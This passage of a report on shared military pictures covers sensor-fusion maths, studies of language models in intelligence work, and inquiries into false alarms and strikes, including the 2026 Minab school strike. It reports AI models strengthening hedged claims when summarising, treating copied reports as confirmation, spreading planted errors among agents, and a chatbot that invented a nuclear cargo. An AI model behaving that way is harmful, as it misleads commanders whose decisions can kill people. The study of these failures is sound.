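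A channel filter needs less data. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes it as an extra filter on the link between two units, which maintains an estimate based only on the data they have already shared. The receiver adds the two units' information and subtracts the shared part:

*P*⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ + *B*⁻¹ − *S*⁻¹

*A* and *B* are the variances of the two units' estimates, *S* is the variance of the shared estimate, and *P* is the variance of the result. In the truck example, unit A's report contributes 1/10,000 and unit B's track contributes 2/10,000. Subtracting the 1/10,000 they share gives 1/*P* = 2/10,000, so the standard deviation is 71 metres, which is correct.

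The method recovers the best possible estimate only if units send a message at every time step without delay and the network has no loops. If unit A reports to B, B to C, and C back to A, the filter on the link from C to A has no record that the data started with A. Designers can remove loops by allowing only one path between any two units, but then losing one link cuts the network in two. Armed forces usually want spare paths because they expect to lose some.

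Even a perfect record of how two tracks were produced does not make them independent. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) points out that tracks of a moving object become correlated because they follow the same object. If two units are tracking a truck and it brakes suddenly, both their filters predict it too far ahead, even if the units have never exchanged a message.

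### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule in 1997 that needs no knowledge of what the estimates share. Covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to 1:

*P*⁻¹ = ω*A*⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹

Here *A*, *B* and *P* are covariance matrices, which describe the size of the error in each direction. In one dimension they are ordinary variances. The software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make *P* as small as possible, and then combines the positions with the same weights:

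*x* = *P*[ω*A*⁻¹*a* + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹*b*]

Covariance intersection prevents double counting. Suppose unit A's information is a private part *U* plus a shared part *S*⁻¹, and unit B's is a private part *V* plus the same *S*⁻¹. Simple addition gives *U* + *V* + 2*S*⁻¹, which counts the shared part twice. Covariance intersection gives ω*U* + (1 − ω)*V* + *S*⁻¹, which counts it once but also reduces the private parts, even though they were real evidence.

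The rule also guarantees that the stated variance is never too small, whatever the correlation. In one dimension the proof is short. If the errors of the two estimates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the combined error is ω(*P*/*A*)*e*₁ + (1 − ω)(*P*/*B*)*e*₂. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. Since *e*₁² averages *A* and *e*₂² averages *B*, the average squared error is at most

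*P*²[ω/*A* + (1 − ω)/*B*] = *P*² × *P*⁻¹ = *P*

This proof does not use the correlation between the errors, but it does assume that *A* and *B* are not too small. If a misaligned radar's stated error is 100 metres and its actual error is 800, covariance intersection will not correct the understatement.

Forsling and colleagues simulated a car and a truck that both track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Simple fusion did well at first, but as the double counting built up, it understated the error in its prediction so much that it overshot when the van turned. Covariance intersection followed the turn. This was a single run, though they describe the result as typical.

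The loss of accuracy is clearest when the two reports are independent and each is equally accurate in every direction. If both have a standard deviation of 100 metres, the formula gives ω/10,000 + (1 − ω)/10,000 = 1/10,000 for any ω, so the result also has a standard deviation of 100 metres. Treating them as independent would correctly have given 71 metres. If one report has a standard deviation of 100 metres and the other 200 metres, the software sets ω to 1 and ignores the less accurate report.

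The loss is much smaller when the sensors see the target from different angles. Suppose one radar has an error of 20 metres north–south and 200 metres east–west, and the other has the reverse. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate has an error of about 20 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 28 metres, which is still far better than either radar alone.

The same idea works for identities. The software takes a weighted geometric average of the odds from two reports instead of multiplying them. If the odds start even, two reports of 4 to 1 combine to give 4 to 1. This is right if one report is a copy of the other and too cautious if they are independent.

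### Recovering part of the loss

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no rule can give a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. Any improvement therefore has to come from knowing something about what they share. (For three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best choice.)

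Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, assume that the correlation comes only from common information. Their rule works like a channel filter that subtracts an upper limit on the shared part:

*P*⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ + *B*⁻¹ − [ω*A* + (1 − ω)*B*]⁻¹

For the two radars at right angles, this gives about 20 metres in each direction, which recovers almost all of the loss. The two tracks cannot share much information, because a shared report that was precise in one direction would have made both tracks precise in that direction. For two reports that are each accurate to 100 metres, the result is still 100 metres, because one could be a complete copy of the other.

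Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), separates each error into a part that may be correlated and a part known to be independent. If two reports each have a 100-metre error and half of each variance is known to be independent, the combined error is 87 metres, compared with 71 for full independence and 100 for no knowledge of the correlation. The split is difficult to determine. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion without any knowledge of the correlation as mature and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research.

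To check whether engineers' assumptions hold, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing the actual gaps between predictions and new measurements with the gaps calculated from the software's error estimates. Suppose a track's stated standard deviation is 50 metres but the true figure is 100, and the new measurements have a standard deviation of 100 metres. The expected squared gap is 12,500 square metres per axis, but the average over many such tracks would be 20,000. A persistent excess of 60 per cent would show that something is wrong. The new measurements must be independent, because further copies of the same report would agree with the track too closely for the check to be reliable.

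### Summaries of summaries

Unlike a track, which has a number for its uncertainty, a written report expresses uncertainty through words such as "may" and "according to one drone crew", and a language model can drop these when it rewrites the text. If a brigade, a division and a corps each use a model to summarise the summary from the level below, a possible column of tanks can be reported as definite by the time a general reads about it.

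Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this effect in five models. They asked the models to rewrite 397 sentences of scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, 20 per cent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 per cent after five.

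The models changed certainty much less often when they rewrote whole radiology reports, which are a fairly good stand-in for intelligence reports because both describe a particular case and grade uncertainty carefully. A single rewrite changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences, although the researchers had not validated that measurement as thoroughly. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing, helped only partly. With that instruction, models paraphrasing scientific findings raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but they still changed it in 40 per cent of the sentences.

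A claim can spread through repetition without sounding more certain. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports that after researchers fed model output back in as input, complete false claims became more common while explicit endorsement of them fell. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be a rumour that stays in reports, always cautiously worded. Translation is another source of error in a multilingual alliance. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation distorts information more as the chain gets longer or includes more languages and models.

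### How models weigh copied reports

Language models can mistake repetition for confirmation, much as people often take colleagues' agreement as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test in which models read false claims either in one report or in three copies attributed to different news outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims in each case.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
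|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note had almost no effect on the two smaller models, while it led Gemini Pro to reject every claim, including true ones. A label showing where a report came from is therefore useful only if the model handles it sensibly, and a command would have to test this for each model it buys.

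*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. The copied news reports may have been so much more persuasive because they appeared under different outlet names. Copies in a military network would also arrive under different names, because each headquarters sends its own version.

Reports from the same source would rarely be exact copies. Three staffs may write quite different reports from one drone flight, much as researchers publish several papers from one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models gave such papers too much weight even when they could recognise that the papers came from the same trial.

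One possible fix is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on artificial cases for which they could calculate the correct probability. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time, so three independent reports that agree justify about 86 per cent confidence, while three copies of one report justify only 65 per cent. Following the instruction and getting closer to the correct probability did not always go together, and the instruction's value depended on how the model had treated the reports without it.

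### Errors among cooperating AI agents

An AI agent, as meant here, is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks and exchanges messages with other programs. A staff might have one agent read drone reports, another read radio intercepts and a third write the summary. Each would take the others' messages as input, so the loop between units A and B could also occur between agents.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three honest agents debate a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that had read the same passages but could not talk to one another.

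With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. In debate the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others, whereas in a vote they outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

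A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy. The questions came from standard tests, and the debates used only the most misleading passages, so we can infer little about a headquarters from the percentages. The advice to let staffs reach a judgement separately before they compare notes probably still applies there, since it depends on who hears what and when.

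Military evidence is usually spread across units. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) comes closer to this by giving each agent only part of the evidence. The agents failed to reach a correct majority in 99 of 360 runs when all were honest, and in 309 when one was deceptive. About half of those 309 runs ended with a majority for the false answer. In the rest, the agents reached no consensus, which would mean delay in a headquarters.

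In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how stale data spreads in six common software frameworks for cooperating agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some set-ups that included a reviewer. An error in an ordinary message would probably spread less readily, because language models are trained to follow their instructions closely.

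How far an error spread depended heavily on where in the network it started. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that started with the coordinator reached all of them, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of them. A fusion centre or a corps intelligence staff has the same central position, so checks matter more there than at the edge of the network. Reports from the edge still need checking, because a worker's error can reach everyone once the coordinator accepts it.

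Xie and colleagues also built a remedy that resembles the history lists for tracks. Their software splits each message into single claims and records where each came from, which other claims it depends on and whether anyone has confirmed it. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends back those that contradict them. Depending on the setting, it checks all, some or none of the rest against outside evidence, and marks unchecked claims as uncertain before passing them on. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a smaller gain from combining outside checks with less trust in unreliable agents, with false claims falling from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent.

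A record of confirmed claims is harder to maintain in a war than in an office, because true claims can become false. Suppose the record correctly lists a bridge as intact at eight in the morning, and artillery destroys it at noon. The first report of its destruction contradicts a confirmed claim, so the software may send it back as an error. To prevent this, the software would have to compare the times of the two observations, and every summary that passes them on would have to include those times.

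## What happened when the picture was wrong or incomplete?

Wrong and incomplete pictures have caused false warnings of nuclear attack and hundreds of deaths. Most of these cases involved no AI. Investigators have traced several of the errors from the display back to their causes. Nobody died in the two oldest cases below, partly because officers could compare their screens with other information.

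### NORAD, November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, watches for missile attacks. A U.S. Senate committee that examined its warning system listed four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's computers processed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the other three.

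Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The system was designed to pass warnings on automatically, so officers at several command posts saw the same false warning at once. Fighters took off, and a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was about to ring the president when he learned that there was no attack.

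The Soviet Union had launched nothing. A simulated attack had got into the live system, though accounts differ on how. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician inserting a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and blames attack-simulation software that was being tested at the time. The difference matters for the remedy, because clearer labels might stop someone from loading the wrong tape but do not help if staff have to test software on the computer that produces real warnings. NORAD set up a separate test facility, and GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected this to prevent a repeat.

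Staff exposed the error by contacting the radar sites, whose crews saw no missiles. The radars sent data to the faulty computer but received none from it, so they provided an independent check. Calling SAC would not have exposed the error, because officers there were seeing the same 1,400 false missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made officers sceptical from the start. In a crisis, they would not have had that reason for doubt.

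Sources disagree on how quickly NORAD recovered. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* puts the time at three minutes. The National Security Archive, which works from declassified documents, says eight minutes passed between the missiles appearing and NORAD concluding that there was no attack. A missile from the Soviet Union takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so eight minutes was more than a quarter of the time available to respond.

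### NORAD, June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the numbers kept changing without any pattern, the Pentagon's screens did not match SAC's, and NORAD's own displays showed no attack.

Again there were no missiles. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The chip was in the equipment that handled outgoing messages, and NORAD's own displays did not depend on it.

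In 1980 the screens disagreed, which gave officers a reason to doubt what they saw, and the sensors confirmed that nothing was coming. That same disagreement makes the 1980 picture score poorly on the measure of commonality described earlier, by which the false picture of 1979 was nearly perfect.

*Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), a memorandum written on the afternoon of the second false alarm, reports that the computers at NORAD and SAC produced almost the same information as they had three days earlier, on 3 June. Some bomber crews started their engines, but officers dealt with the alarm without calling another threat conference, and the president's airborne command post stayed where it was. The quicker recovery was welcome, but an officer who has seen two false alarms in a week may be slower to believe a real one. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told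 President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added checks for errors in outgoing ones. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents and that correcting the chip, test procedures and test facilities cost over $16 million.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civil and military traffic, and flew towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same track over a data link. But operators aboard Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed.

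USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that its Aegis system had measured the airliner's climb correctly. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led operators to distort what they read.

The "F-14" label probably began when an operator manually attached another aircraft's military code to the airliner by mistake. He had pointed the ship's transponder equipment at the airport and apparently left it there, so it picked up the code from an aircraft on the ground after the airliner had left.

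A reused track number may explain the reports that the airliner was descending. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while Sides labelled it 4131. The system then merged the two tracks under 4131, and another ship assigned 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. Later analysts have suggested that when the captain asked about 4474, an operator read him the correct height and speed for the naval aircraft instead of the airliner's. This explanation fits the evidence well but is unproven, and the Fogarty inquiry emphasised stress.

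The display did little to help the crew notice the error. The large screens showed the airliner's position but not its height, which operators had to read as digits on a smaller screen and compare with earlier readings to tell whether it was rising. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. The captain of Sides had already decided that the aircraft was no threat, but Vincennes still fired. The ships shared the track but had no equally quick way to share their assessments of it.

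### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April.

In the Tornado's case, the jet was returning to its base in Kuwait, but the battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, diving towards the battery. Only the battery's own crew had this picture. The battery had no direct data link to the wider air picture because its full communications equipment had not yet arrived.

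Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that a descending jet could meet them. The battery asked the aircraft for an identification reply and received none. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, which is unencrypted. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and believed they were the target.

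The software also classified the F/A-18 as a missile, this time a ballistic one. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, the battalion's command post told its batteries to ready their launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order was enough to make it fire, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the poor identification equipment and the weak links between Patriot, airborne radars and Aegis ships, and warned that officials tended to assume these systems routinely shared and matched their tracks. It also cited the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so one false identification per 10,000 sorties would have put about four aircraft at risk.

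### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2025, the US Navy published its investigation of a similar error. On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking with missiles and drones. The cruiser's crew saw tracks that they took for incoming anti-ship missiles.

The tracks were two F/A-18s returning to their carrier. Gettysburg fired a missile at each. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other missed.

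Equipment meant to help the cruiser identify friendly aircraft and exchange tracks with other ships had been unreliable. The investigators nevertheless judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to the ship. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team did not help him regain a better one. The investigators also criticised the lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group. The case is hard to classify because better links would have given the crew more evidence that the jets were friendly, but the crew did not make full use of the evidence it already had.

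### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack, and that all six crew members had ejected and survived. Some press accounts said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles.

No published investigation establishes what the Kuwaiti display showed, whether anyone else saw the same tracks, or whether the American jets answered requests for identification. The Defense.info commentary mentioned earlier blames a failure to share tracks between national air pictures. That may be right, but on the public evidence, a broken transponder or a pilot's mistake would explain the losses equally well.

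The Kuwaitis had reason to fear the opposite error, missing a real threat. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba. According to a heavily redacted Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar did not detect the drone, and loudspeakers had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck. As far as is known, no other sensor detected it either, so sharing data could not have corrected the picture.

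### Minab: a school in a target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what is known comes from unnamed officials, through journalists who are often summarising another newspaper's work.

US databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the inquiry. In this account, planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Officers at US Central Command used the database record to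 produce the coordinates for the strike. People briefed on the early findings told the New York Times that the data had come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to TRT World's summary of the newspaper's report.

The building had been a school for about ten years. A wall separated it from the naval compound next door, and its separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post (2026) analysis of satellite images. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) includes an image from December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

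The missiles apparently hit the intended coordinates. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack next door explained its destruction, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The error was therefore in how the building was identified, because its label was out of date after its use changed.

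A target database is a file of places that analysts have judged to be of military interest. An entry stays the same until someone changes it, so a building listed as a barracks keeps that label even without new detections. In a live picture, by contrast, a track fades or disappears when sensors stop detecting the object. Database entries and live tracks can appear on the same screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who called Maven's display in Iran a "common operating picture".

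### Minab: the analyst's note and the alerts

The US government had the correct information, but it never reached the people who chose the targets. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database.

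This was a weakness of the whole system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. The target database is built around MIDB, a 1980s program that still depends heavily on entries typed by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

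Old photographs do not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall, the pitch and the playground markings were visible from above. If that date is right, either nobody looked at the image closely or someone did and trusted the label over the image. People familiar with the operation say in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) that analysts missed subtle but important changes, but the UN mission considered the building readily identifiable as a school.

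Some officers may have had a direct warning that the data were old. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old records, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026), who summarises the report, adds that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first. That order made sense for protecting American pilots, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites largely unchecked. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the decision to ignore the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

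The officials Bloomberg cited described a somewhat different failure, in which some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it was not clear why. A commander who dismisses an alert knows that the record may be out of date, but a user who expects an alert and sees none may believe the record is current. Both accounts could be true, since they may describe different people or different software. It is unclear whether the platform with the alerts was Maven. More alerts would help users who received none, but not commanders who saw them and went ahead.

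### Minab: pace and staff

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Work on target lists, which once took hours, took minutes. Bloomberg's sources said the demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to confirm targets.

Planners had known about the fixed sites for years, so the rate of strikes does not by itself show how long anyone had to check the targets. If checking a site against recent images and public maps takes half an hour, a thousand sites would take 500 hours. Ten people could finish that in a little over a week of normal working days, and one person in about three months.

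Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Across the Pentagon, such teams had lost about 90 per cent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A full team might also have missed the error, but recognising civilian buildings was part of its job, and its members had less reason than the planners to accept the military label.

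American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

Speed had military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools let commanders sift vast amounts of data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy could react. By early April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. But a misidentified school adds as much to a count of targets as a correctly identified missile battery. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

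### Minab: human error or AI?

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality.

Many officials and former officers also blame people. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same conclusion from its own sources. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike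 was a failure of basic targeting doctrine and that an image from an intelligence agency is only the start of a targeter's work.

The evidence indicates that the error originated with people, who classified the building, recorded the correction in the wrong place and approved the strike. The false label at Minab was years older than the software that used it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. AI can also create false claims. Torpey describes a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, which American forces then nearly boarded.

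Maven may still have contributed to the outcome. The officials cited by Bloomberg said the investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing failure, along with bad intelligence and outdated images. Software that works as designed can still contribute to a failure if it turns an unverified record into a recommendation and its users assume it has checked the record, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir's denial and the investigators' reported finding can therefore both be true.

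After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the kind of check some users had expected was technically possible, although Palantir may have had no duty to provide it earlier. Nobody has published how many bad records the features find or miss. In a case like Minab, if they searched only the target database, they would find consistent entries for a military site. They would need the 2019 note, a recent image or a public map to discover the school.

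### Minab: the dead and the inquiry

No final count of the dead exists. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026) gives the same figures from the news outlet Drop Site News: at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Drop Site's reporters interviewed many witnesses, but the match is so exact that they could also have used the prosecutor's list. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

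Other totals are higher. TRT World gives 175. Gulf News says Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, but Aydogan says they reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which would make 182. Someone may have miscopied the total as a count of children.

The inquiry has moved slowly in public. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, and Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A preliminary investigation reached the same conclusion in March. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran, and his administration has not publicly accepted responsibility.

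In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission said the failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission is not a court and could not examine the Pentagon's internal records. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

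Officials said in the autumn that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a plan to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared the report complete. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

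### Sharing, failing to share and misreading

The table sorts the cases by whether sharing spread the error, a failure to share left it uncorrected, or people misread correct data.

| Case | Main type | Other contribution |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Error spread by sharing | Tests on the live system |
| NORAD, 1980 | Error spread by sharing | Different screens showed different numbers, which exposed it |
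| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Misreading of correct data | A shared track number changed and another aircraft received the old one |
| Tornado, 2003 | Failure to share | Broad software criteria and no transponder reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False classification by software | Automatic mode and weak links to other systems |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Misreading of available data | Unreliable identification and data links |
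| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Minab, 2026 | Failure to share | An old record spread through a shared database |

Only the two NORAD cases mainly involved errors that spread through sharing. The list is too short to show that sharing is safe, and an error that reaches every headquarters in a nuclear crisis could do more damage than all the other cases combined. The list also does not show how often a shared picture has prevented a shootdown, because inquiries seldom examine flights that land safely.

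A link to the wider air picture might well have saved the Tornado's crew. Vincennes had a working link, and the aircraft's correct altitude was available, so more data would have helped little without a clearer display or a quick way for the captain of Sides to object.

Minab belongs under two headings because planners used a false record without seeing its correction. The false record was in their database, so it was carried into Maven, the target list and finally the missiles. The correction was in a tool that none of them consulted. Connecting the database to that tool would have given someone a chance to notice the conflict, provided that a hurried commander did not dismiss the note as one more alert.

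## Why do people miss errors in a picture they share?

At Minab, planners apparently trusted a record that nobody had checked. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Operators aboard USS Vincennes did the opposite and disregarded correct data on their own screens. Rejecting a machine's output when it deserves more trust is called algorithm aversion. Sharing a picture adds another problem, because officers who have all accepted the same wrong symbol seem to confirm one another.

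### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an officer acts on something the machine got wrong, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, she does nothing because the machine gave no warning, even though the evidence was in front of her.

Errors of omission can be very common. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

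A more reliable machine can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one label in 200 is wrong and checking a label takes 30 seconds, an officer spends an average of 100 minutes for every error she finds. After a week without finding any, she will probably check less. Checking less may be sensible for most labels, but not for the few that lead to a missile strike.

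Undue distrust also causes errors. If an officer identifies 75 per cent of aircraft correctly and ignores an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, she makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases, while the aid would have made 10.

### A survey experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden.

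In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent, those with a moderate background changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. However, these figures measure reliance, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

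Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. After AI advice, those who had got every practice question right changed about 18 per cent of their answers, while those who had got none right changed more than 25 per cent.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

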